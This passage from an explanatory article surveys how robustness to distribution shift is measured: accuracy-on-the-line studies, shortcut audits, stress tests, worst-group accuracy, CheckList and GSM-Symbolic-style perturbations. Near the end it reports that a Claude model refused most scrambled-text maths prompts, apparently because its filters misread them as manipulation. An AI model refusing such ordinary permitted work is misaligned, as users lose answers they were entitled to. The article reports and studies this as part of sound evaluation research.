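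Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation. If a is positive, the two accuracies rise together, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If a is negative, models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse under shift. In practice, researchers compute the Pearson correlation between the transformed accuracies. This correlation ranges from −1 (a perfect falling line) to 1 (a perfect rising line).

Miller and colleagues prove that a rising line appears in a simple artificial setting. Each input is a list of d numbers, and the two classes form round clouds with opposite centres. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α, multiplies the spread of the clouds by γ, and also pushes the centres along a random direction. For a linear classifier trained on the original data:

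Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

The approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With their simulation's values of α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy would get about 81.5% under shift, and one with 95% would get about 87.5%.

The proof assumes that the random direction is independent of the classifier. In a space with many dimensions, such a direction is nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier uses, so a shift along it does little damage. The proof does not cover reversing a shortcut, because that changes a feature the classifier has learned to use.

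Miller and colleagues infer that raising ordinary accuracy also improves robustness for the shifts where they found a line, though they add that it may not be the only or best way to improve shifted accuracy. They also report exceptions. On the tumour slides of Camelyon17, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the unseen hospital. On CIFAR-10 pictures, r² was only 0.44 with plain random noise but 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the pictures, meaning that its pixel values varied together in the same way. A line can therefore weaken for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

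### When a shift reveals a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that accuracy on the line, the pattern in which models that do better on the original test set also do better on the shifted one, comes from the choice of test sets. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a shortcut, and show that the pattern disappears when these conditions hold. The main condition, given in a workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the shift must either reverse the shortcut's link with the label or make it sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

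The cow and camel example shows how weak is weak enough. Take the case in which the background is right in 97% of the training photographs and shape is right 95% of the time everywhere. A model follows the background on a random share r of the photographs and the shape on the rest. If the background agrees with the animal in q percent of the shifted photographs, the model's accuracies in percent are:

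ordinary accuracy = 95 + 2r

shifted accuracy = 95 + (q − 95) × r

When q = 96, the background is less reliable than in the ordinary test set, but models that rely on it more still score higher on both sets, so the line slopes upward. It slopes downward only when q is below 95, the percentage accuracy a model gets by using shape alone. For example, when q = 80, a model that always follows the background scores 97% on the ordinary set and 80% on the shifted one, while a model that never follows it scores 95% on both.

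Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading shifted test sets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They call such sets misspecified for testing robustness to shortcuts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains that a model that uses every correlation in its training data still does well under shift on a misspecified benchmark. The article's medical example is a model that learned to recognise a collapsed lung partly from the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. X-rays of untreated patients would expose this shortcut, but X-rays from a second hospital would not if most of its patients with a collapsed lung also had tubes.

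A few widely used sets have such a change built in. ColoredMNIST contains handwritten digits in colours that predict the label, and the link between colour and label is reversed in one of its three domains. Waterbirds places land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds, and classifiers are scored on the combination of bird and background where they do worst. Both sets are artificial, and for more natural ones, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for events that break an old pattern, such as a pandemic.

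Reversing the correlation between a shortcut and the label can greatly reduce test accuracy. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which colour agreed with the label in 98% of training examples and 2% of test examples. A model trained in the ordinary way scored almost 99% on the training data and 14% on the test data, while a rule that used only shape scored about 85% on both.

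Whether a test set exposes a shortcut also depends on the training data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to ColoredMNIST. When colour in the new domain was related to the label in the usual way, models were still far less accurate in the domain where that relationship is reversed than in a typical domain. The gap was much smaller when the new domain also reversed the relationship, because the models could then learn from the training data that colour was unreliable.

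The choice of test set can also change which training method looks better. On DomainBed, ordinary training did about as well as methods designed for unfamiliar domains. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared ordinary training with one of those methods, invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a rule that works equally well in several training environments. The study applied three kinds of shortcut to three text datasets. Across the nine combinations, invariant risk minimisation scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training on the ordinary test sets, but 6.9 to 58.1 points higher on shifted test sets where the shortcut was fully reversed. These gains don't show how often such a reversal happens in use.

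Researchers disagree about whether benchmarks should change the link between features and labels. *NICO++* (2023), which introduced a large image benchmark, argues that a good test should have limited concept shift (a change in how inputs relate to labels) and large covariate shift (a change in which inputs appear). The disagreement is partly about which claim to test. Many new backgrounds can show whether a classifier copes with unfamiliar scenery, but testing whether grass misleads it requires photographs in which relying on grass gives the wrong label.

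### Finding reversals inside an existing test set

Average accuracy may hide such photographs in a test set. Suppose three models have ordinary accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90%. On 800 of 1,000 shifted photographs they score 60%, 70% and 80%, and on the other 200 they score 50%, 40% and 30%. Their overall shifted accuracies are 58%, 64% and 70%, which looks like accuracy on the line, even though the model with the highest overall accuracy does worst on those 200 photographs.

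Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues wrote an algorithm, OODSelect, to search for subsets of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Train many different models on the same training data. The study used between 710 and 4,200 per dataset.
2. Measure each model's ordinary accuracy and put it on the probit scale.
3. Build a table with a row for each model and a column for each item in the shifted test set, and enter 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
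4. Choose the number of items to select, S, and give every item a weight between 0 and 1.
5. Adjust the weights step by step to make this sum as small as possible: correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the weighted items + λ × (S − total weight)². The second term, whose strength λ sets, keeps the subset close to the chosen size. The weights tend to end near 0 or 1, so they pick out a subset.
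6. Compute the correlation on that subset with models that played no part in the selection.

On camera-trap photographs from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, the correlation was 0.89 over the whole shifted set but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 photographs, about 16% of the set. The example pictures from the subset show bobcats partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded ones show bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

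The chest X-ray result covers a far larger share of its test set. The models learned from four collections to distinguish X-rays with any abnormal finding from those with none, and the shifted test set came from a fifth collection. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The next table gives the largest subset in each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues treat values between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak.

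| Shifted test set | Items | Largest subset with a reversal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 (Camelyon17) | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs from another collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 (Camelyon17) | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
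| Camera trap at a new site (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

A large reversal does not always exist. For the sketches in PACS, the correlation was 0.81 over the full set and about zero when the algorithm had to select 60% of them.

A correlation gives the direction of a trend and how closely the models follow it, but not its size. If a better model were 1 point less accurate on 77% of the X-rays and 20 points more accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy would be 3.8 points higher. A hospital would need to know how many points the better models lose on the X-rays where they do worse, and which patients are affected.

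### How much a selected subset proves

A sceptic can object that the algorithm's selection method guarantees its result. The 71,433 images can form an enormous number of subsets, and choosing images that the better models get wrong will produce a negative correlation even if the errors are accidental.

The separate models in step 6 are the main defence against selecting images that merely catch the accidental errors of some models. If the selection had done only that, the correlation should not stay negative for other models. Models of similar design could still share accidental errors, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with entirely different families of networks for selection and evaluation. The correlations changed in strength, but the conclusion stayed the same.

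They also compared OODSelect with simpler ways to choose a subset. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set. Subsets of the most misclassified items had correlations near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't produce the reversal. Choosing the items least like the training data, as measured by the image model CLIP, often gave a positive correlation. Subsets that OODSelect chose independently at different sizes overlapped more than arbitrary subsets would.

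These controls make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't establish that a shortcut is the cause. All the models are tested on the same images, some of which may be mislabelled. An accurate model that classifies a mislabelled image correctly is marked wrong, while a weaker model sometimes matches the wrong label by mistake. Enough such images would also produce a negative correlation that carries over to new models. The comparison with the most misclassified items makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

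Patient records offer some independent evidence for the X-ray images, but most of the other datasets have no such records. In the X-ray subset, 68% of images had a condition in the category "Pleural Other", which concerns the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% in the full set. The share with no finding hardly changed (39% and 38%). Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also had AI models describe what the selected images had in common, but the descriptions were not reliable.

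A published subset may not work for a model with different training data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text, without training them on these tasks. The correlations on the selected subsets were all positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against calling these models robust, because both test sets may differ from the training data, or both may be included in it. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested vision-language models on items built around misleading correlations, and the best model got 37.9% right.

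### Why studies can miss a falling line

A plot of ordinary against shifted accuracy also depends on which models the researcher includes. Suppose every model in a study follows the background on 20% of the photographs and judges the rest by shape, and the models differ only in their accuracy on the rest, which ranges from 70% to 95%. The background agrees with the animal 97% of the time in training and 3% of the time under shift. The weakest model then scores 75.4% on the ordinary test set and 56.6% on the shifted one, and the best scores 95.4% and 76.6%. The line rises even though the shortcut has reversed and every model's accuracy has dropped by 18.8 points. The line would fall only if the study included models that differed in how much they used the background.

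In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier studies missed cases where accuracy on shifted data falls as ordinary accuracy rises, for this kind of reason. They started from ten image networks for Camelyon17 that differed only in their random seed. They retrained each network's last layer with ten further seeds and for one to ten passes through the training data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every network, classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse at the unseen hospital. The range of ordinary accuracy was narrow, so they also trained 24,000 classifiers with a method that pushes them to use different features. These covered a wider range and showed the inverse pattern much more clearly, along with a region where both accuracies rose together.

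They then plotted only the classifiers from the first batch that had trained for ten passes, with all ten networks in one plot. The points formed a vertical line, and the falling trends were no longer visible. Teney and colleagues also found falling trends on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds and a set of research abstracts from different periods.

They describe five patterns, the first four of which an earlier large study had also reported.

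| Pattern in the plot | Usual reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift, and better models do better on both sets | ImageNet to ImageNetV2 |
| Vertical line | Underspecification: equal ordinary accuracy, different shifted accuracy | PACS sketches to photographs |
| No clear trend | Underspecification, with ordinary accuracy varying as well | Two sites in Terra Incognita |
| Flat line at low shifted accuracy | The shift is so severe that no model does well | Infographics to quick drawings |
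| Falling line | The training data reward features that mislead under the shift | Camelyon17 |

If shifted accuracy falls as ordinary accuracy rises, the task itself does not necessarily force that trade-off. On Camelyon17, methods that add knowledge of the task have exceeded both the highest ordinary and the highest shifted accuracy in these experiments. Teney and colleagues also say it is hard to estimate how often this pattern occurs.

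The results of Teney and colleagues make it harder to choose training settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rejected choosing them by accuracy on the test style, because the test would then no longer measure performance on an unseen style. But a researcher who keeps only the models with the best ordinary accuracy will discard any model that has lower ordinary accuracy but does better under shift, without seeing its shifted score. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking performance on several distributions instead of relying on one measure.

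Noisy training data can also make accuracy on the shifted test set fall as held-out accuracy rises. To fit a wrong label exactly, a model must use incidental details of that example, and relying on those details may cause more errors once the data change. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noise together with irrelevant features can be enough to produce this negative correlation. They prove a lower bound on the error under shift for a linear classifier and show the effect on synthetic and real datasets.

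More data did not fix this problem and sometimes made it worse, though it does help in other settings. In a ColoredMNIST experiment in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), ordinary training was 13 points behind a reference model given only grey images when both had 500 training examples, but only 3 points behind when both had 2,000. A tester who sees a falling line or a large gap still has to find out what caused it.

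### Shortcuts that survive the shift

Some shortcuts help on popular shifted test sets. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, looked for shortcuts in image frequencies. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine detail, and a small selection of these patterns often corresponds to a texture. For each ImageNet class, their method searched for a small set of frequencies, about 5% of the total, that was enough for a model to recognise the class. They then filtered the pictures to keep only those frequencies, and counted the class as having a shortcut if the model recognised more than a chosen share of them. The strongest case was "window screen", where one network recognised 66% of the original pictures and 94% of the filtered ones, which kept little but the texture.

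Models generally did better on shortcut classes, which they could recognise from a few frequencies, than on other classes in ImageNetV2 and the corrupted pictures of ImageNet-C. This comparison alone proves little, because the shortcut classes may simply be easier. But the same models did worse on the shortcut classes in ImageNet-R, whose paintings, toys and other renditions keep little of the original texture, and a difference in difficulty would not readily explain that reversal.

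Wang and colleagues also compared two networks with similar ImageNet accuracy, 80.6% and 80.1%. The first relied on frequency shortcuts more than any other network they tested, yet it scored 57.7% on ImageNet-C, against 48.9% for the second. The networks differ in design, so the shortcuts may not explain the gap. But a tester who saw only the ImageNet-C scores would have judged the first network more robust and missed its dependence on texture.

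### A checklist for auditing a shifted test set

1. Name the shortcut that the test should expose, and count how often it agrees with the correct label in the training data and in the shifted set. The agreement has to fall below the accuracy of the cue that the model ought to use.
2. Train one reference model that sees only the shortcut, such as the background with the animal cut out, and one that cannot see it, such as a model trained on grey images. If the first does well on the shifted set, the shortcut has survived the shift.
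3. Plot ordinary against shifted accuracy for models that differ in seed, training time and training method as well as design, and look at each training run separately. If the line still rises, don't use the set as evidence that a method removes shortcuts.
4. If there is no rising line, check for other causes before blaming a shortcut. These include wrong labels and near-duplicate test items. Miller and colleagues found in an artificial CIFAR-10 experiment that many similar test items made shifted accuracy much more variable.
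5. Search for subsets where better models do worse, and confirm the result with models that had no part in the search. Report the loss in percentage points as well as the correlation, and have someone inspect the items and their labels.
6. Repeat the audit when the training data change, and don't call the set shifted for a model whose training data are unknown.
7. List the shortcuts that the set leaves untested. Waterbirds covers only the background, as *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) points out, so a model that passes it may still depend on some other cue.

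## Stress tests on subgroups and on paired inputs

Average accuracy on a shifted test set can stay high while a system fails one small group of patients or changes its answer because of a typing error. Testers look for such failures with stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to check one stated requirement on a system's behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- Stratified evaluations split a test set by some feature, such as skin type, and compare accuracy between the groups.
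- Shifted evaluations measure average accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a specific way, as ImageNet-C and ObjectNet do.
- Contrastive evaluations change one thing about an input and compare the system's outputs before and after.

The melanoma classifier shows why a tester might prefer a contrastive evaluation to a stratified one. Existing photographs with and without ink would be easy to compare, but the marked lesions may be harder to classify. The 2019 study removed that difference by photographing the same lesions with and without ink. A matched comparison like this tests only the change that the tester thought to make.

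### Changing only the random seed

D'Amour and colleagues used stress tests to measure how much a system's behaviour depends on chance in training. They trained several copies of a system on the same data, changing only the random seed or another minor detail, and confirmed that the copies had nearly equal held-out accuracy. They then ran the stress tests on every copy and examined how much the scores varied.

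For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on 300 million pictures. The BiT copies shared that first stage and differed only in the final training on ImageNet. The table gives each set's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The corruptions are at the highest severity in ImageNet-C.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | BiT |
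|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Among copies of the same network, a ResNet-50, D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on corrupted pictures. On pixelated pictures, a copy one standard deviation above the average gets 22.1% right, and one the same distance below gets 17.3%.

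The average drop measures how badly this kind of system copes with pixelation, while the spread shows how well one copy's score represents the others. Suppose a researcher trains one network by each of two methods, and they score 19% and 22% on pixelated pictures. If both methods have ResNet-50's spread, the seeds alone produce gaps with a standard deviation of 2.4 × √2, or 3.4 points, so the 3-point gap is weak evidence that the second method is better. D'Amour and colleagues therefore treat a stress-test result as describing one trained model, and ask for several seeds before anyone draws conclusions about a design or training method.

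Copies of a network can have similar accuracy and still disagree on many individual pictures. On ObjectNet, the standard deviation of accuracy across copies of ResNet-50 was only 0.2 points, yet two copies gave different answers on 50.9% of the pictures on average. On ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes, they disagreed on 24.5%. Some increase is expected, because networks that make more errors have more ways to disagree.

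Small test sets also widen the spread between copies. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from their training than on the ordinary test set. But the new camera's set had only 287 images, and the ordinary set had 3,712. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether this difference could explain the extra variation and found it unlikely (p = 0.007).

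The random seed can also change which patients a system flags. One of their case studies used a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. The researchers took existing records, shifted the time of day of every entry, and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. These edits should have had little effect on the predictions of a network that relied on the patient's physiology, though a small change in predicted risk would not be an error, because kidney function varies somewhat over the day. Two copies of the network that differed only in their seed both changed their predictions, one far more than the other, and the two copies mostly reversed their decisions at different points in the patients' records.

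D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of BERT, a 2018 language model, that score how similar two sentences are. They measured how much the score for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" changed when they replaced "woman" with "man", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between this change and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. This correlation was only weakly related to accuracy on the task, so a developer could choose a version with a weaker gender association and lose little accuracy.

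### Worst-group accuracy

The simplest summary of a stratified evaluation is worst-group accuracy:

worst-group accuracy = the lowest value, over all groups, of (correct answers in the group ÷ items in the group)

Suppose a system is right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time in a group that makes up 5% of the test set. Its accuracy on everyone else is then (95 − 0.05 × 60) ÷ 0.95, or 96.8%. If the developers raised the small group's accuracy from 60% to 80%, halving its errors, overall accuracy would rise by one percentage point.

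The worst group is often small, so its measured accuracy is much less certain than the average accuracy. The next table gives the 95% margin of error for this example.

| Items in the test set | Items in the small group | Margin on the overall 95% | Margin on the group's 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | ±1.4 points | ±13.6 points |
| 10,000 | 500 | ±0.4 points | ±4.3 points |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | ±0.1 points | ±1.4 points |

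The tester needs about 2,300 items from the small group to reduce its margin of error to 2 points. A random sample would need about 46,000 items to include that many, so it is usually cheaper to collect extra items from the group and report its accuracy separately.

The lowest of several measured group accuracies tends to underestimate the system's true worst-group accuracy. If a system's true accuracy is 90% in each of ten groups, and each group has 50 test items, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 83% on average by chance alone. The more groups a tester defines, the lower this minimum will be, even if the system is equally accurate on all of them. One remedy is to identify the worst group on one half of the data and measure its accuracy on the other half.

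D'Amour and colleagues compared ten copies of a classifier of skin conditions and found that accuracy on some skin types varied more between copies than overall accuracy did. To check whether this was only because the groups were small, they shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images and measured the variation in the resulting random groups. Random groups often varied as much as one skin type with 437 images (p = 0.29), but rarely as much as another with 798 (p = 0.03). Since they tested four skin types, the chance of at least one p-value that low is around 11% even if skin type has no effect on the variation, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

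Stratified evaluation also requires a group label for each item. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared methods for correcting image classifiers that rely on misleading features. Many of the methods depend on group labels, which people often cannot supply by hand. An automated tool for finding the groups worked poorly on complex features and very small groups. Delzer and Bender also found that the validation data contained too few minority examples for developers to choose reliably between models. If there are 20 such examples, one lucky answer raises the group's accuracy by 5 percentage points.

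As with a shifted test set, low accuracy in a group may only mean that its items are harder. Two ways to help check this are to measure human accuracy on the same groups and to run a paired test, which changes only the feature that defines the group and keeps the rest of the input the same.

### Tests of invariance and of expected change

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted paired tests from software engineering for language systems. Their method, CheckList, has the tester list the abilities that a task needs, such as handling negation or names, and write up to three types of test for each:

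- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. A system that judges whether a text is positive or negative should recognise "I didn't love the food" as negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline should not alter how positive the system judges it to be.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the answer one way or at least not the other. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint should not make the system judge it more positive.

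Testers can use templates to write many examples at once. Filling each of the three gaps in "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" with five options gives 125 sentences. Invariance and directional tests can also use unlabelled text, because the tester only needs to know how two answers should relate, not what either should be.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, and three commercial services from late 2019 on text about airlines. On an ordinary test of the task, BERT had 92.7% accuracy and RoBERTa had 94.8%. The table shows how often each system failed.

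| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance: change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Minimum functionality: negation separated from the positive word | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

An example of the last test is "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." These failure rates describe the templates, and customers may rarely write such sentences, so the rates don't predict how often a service will err in use, but developers can use them to find what to fix. In a trial of the method, the team behind a commercial sentiment system found new bugs in the system, which they had already tested extensively.

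Passing invariance tests alone is weak evidence of robustness. A system that labels every message neutral never changes its answer, so it passes all of them. An evaluation also needs tests that require the answer to change.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) recommends that the people who build a dataset also create contrast sets by slightly editing some of its test items, usually so that the correct answer changes. In one example, a model has to classify a sentence as true or false of a pair of photographs. The original sentence, about two similar dogs facing each other, is true. Changing "two" to "three" or "dogs" to "cats" makes it false. A model that relies on the general look of the scene will output "true" for all three versions.

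The editors work without seeing any model's answers, because otherwise they would tend to collect failures peculiar to that model. For many datasets, around 1,000 edited items took about a week of one person's work. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and models performed up to 25% worse on them than on the original test sets. The researchers stress that contrast sets can only reveal failures. A model that passes may still fail on other small edits, since nobody can label every possible variation of an item.

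### Scoring by pair

A tester can score paired inputs item by item or count a pair as correct only if both answers are right. Gardner and colleagues use the stricter rule, which they call contrast consistency and which requires the model to get every item in a contrast set right. If the edit changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no" in each of 100 pairs, a model that always answers "yes" gets 100 of the 200 items right but none of the pairs.

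| Model | Items right | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the edited detail in every pair | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Gets 60 pairs fully right and ignores the detail in the other 40 | 80% | 60% |
| Gets 80 pairs fully right and both items wrong in the other 20 | 80% | 80% |

The last two models have the same item accuracy, but only one of them often misses the detail that decides the answer. If item accuracy a is at least one half, pair accuracy lies between 2a − 1 and a. It equals a² if errors within a pair are independent.

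Counting a set as correct only if the model gets every item right is a harsher test for larger sets. A model that gets each item right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets 81% of pairs fully right but only 59% of sets of five. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in a model's results when an edit should leave the correct answer the same. For example, a model might attempt 1,000 problems and then reworded versions of them, failing 100 that it had solved and solving 80 that it had failed. Its accuracy would fall by just 2 points, although 18% of its results had switched between right and wrong. Some language models give different answers to identical text, so the tester should first repeat the original problems to measure how many results change without rewording.

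### Changing the names and numbers in a problem

School mathematics problems suit this kind of test because a computer can produce new versions and calculate their answers. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates whose names and numbers can be changed. Each template includes conditions that keep the problem sensible, such as a whole-number answer. The study generated 50 versions of each problem, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 language models. A model that had memorised the published problems, or that matched new problems to familiar ones, should do worse on the new versions.

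They also added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Some models subtracted those five from the total.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
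| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models of the time probably imitated reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. The tests with new names and numbers support this conclusion more for some models than for others. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed, and o1-mini did slightly better on the new versions. The irrelevant clauses affected every model in the table far more, though some of those clauses might mislead people too.

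### Sampling noise and larger numbers

The original score in each comparison comes from only 100 problems. For a model that gets 87 of them right, the 95% margin of error is 6.6 points, so most of Gemma2-9b-it's 7.9-point drop could be due to chance in the original score. In their main significance test, Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact and found a statistically significant drop for most models. They acknowledge that the results would not be significant under the assumptions of critics who allow for uncertainty in both scores, but they don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main argument.

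They also divided the 5,000 problems into 50 sets, each with one version of every template, and pointed out that Gemma2-9B's scores on its best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points. The standard deviation between its sets was about 3 points, so a gap that large is ordinary among 50 sets. The variation still shows that the model solves some versions of a problem and fails others, because a model that solved either all versions of a problem or none would have the same score on every set.

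Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the open models and a method that accounts for the shared templates. In simplified form, their statistical model is:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline for the template + effect of being a new version

The baseline allows some problems to be harder than others. Redrawing the 100 templates at random 2,000 times, and refitting the statistical model each time, showed how uncertain the effect was. The effect was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models before any correction for multiple tests, compared with about one expected by chance. The other 12 models may also have got slightly worse, but a drop of a few points is hard to detect with 100 original problems.

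Another objection is that the new versions are harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose number ranges close to the originals and checked the number of digits in the answers, but Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the problem texts were systematically larger in the new versions. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem. A problem with 8 and 40 scores 0.90 + 1.60, or 2.5, and one with 12 and 350 scores 3.6. When they added this measure to the statistical model, the effect of being a new version was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

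The remaining drops had different likely causes. Phi-2's drop persisted when the researchers reworded the worked examples in the prompt, but disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic. This suggests that Phi-2 struggled more with calculation than with logic. Calculation errors count against a claim about school mathematics, but much less against one about logical reasoning. Two other models showed the drop only with the original prompt and were wholly or partly unaffected by large numbers. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for these drops other than patterns learned from the training data.

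Letting a model write programs doesn't always make it more robust. On GSM-Symbolic, *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that a method based on code execution was the least robust to changed names and numbers. The model could already do the arithmetic reliably without code, and when it translated a problem into code incorrectly, the computer ran the faulty code as written.

### What such tests show for newer models

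Later tests alter problems more systematically. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change to the 100 problems that GSM-Symbolic is based on, each at several strengths, and shows how accuracy varies with strength. Distracting context caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. *GSM-SEM* (2026) generates new versions of problems that keep the original final answer. This avoids the work of finding new answers, but a model that had memorised the published answer could still get the new version right.

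In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) kept the numbers unchanged, because a failure on a problem with new numbers could come from either the logic or the arithmetic. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and altered their text in 13 ways. Some alterations added double negatives or swapped words for their opposites, with a key. Others reversed the words, mixed two problems together or wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explained how to recover the original text for every alteration except the double negatives.

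GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. All the models handled the changes of wording relatively well, and these are closest to what a user might do by accident. The open models failed mostly on scrambled text.

Recovering the altered text is an extra task, although Golikov and colleagues describe the alterations as leaving each problem's difficulty unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the 34-point gap must come from reading the grid or from the effort it takes. Answers that reached the length limit also counted as wrong. The large drops therefore show that a model cannot reliably decode and solve a problem in one go, which is a narrower finding than weak mathematical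 reasoning.

Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer most of the prompts that contained scrambled symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attempts at manipulation. A refusal fails the user but doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem, so testers should report refusals separately from wrong answers.

For models that read images, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* used pairs to confirm that a particular feature had caused an error. For example, an umbrella held on a sunny day can lead a model to answer that it is raining. For each candidate feature, the researchers generated ten pictures with the feature and ten without, all with the same correct answer. They kept a feature if it lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This selection inflates the measured effect for those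 three models, and GPT-4o had a further disadvantage because it had got the original questions wrong.

The selection did not use OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, both from 2025. On generated pictures with the misleading feature, they answered 50.0% and 51.5% of the questions correctly, where random guessing would score 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored 85.5% and 82.0%. The ordinary questions are not matched to the generated pictures, so part of the gap may arise because the questions about the generated pictures are harder or the images are artificial.

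Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on generated pictures with some of the misleading features raised its accuracy on questions with other such features from 35.2% to 78.4%. However, its overall performance fell by 14%, which suggests that the associations it had learned to ignore were often useful on ordinary questions.

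## Searching for the worst case

Stress tests check particular changes to a picture, but a tester who expects someone to try to fool the classifier needs to know whether any change could make it fail.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy, a worst-case measure, as the share of items that a classifier gets right under every allowed change. An image counts as a failure if the classifier gets even one allowed version wrong, whereas ImageNet-C averages a model's errors over fixed corruptions.

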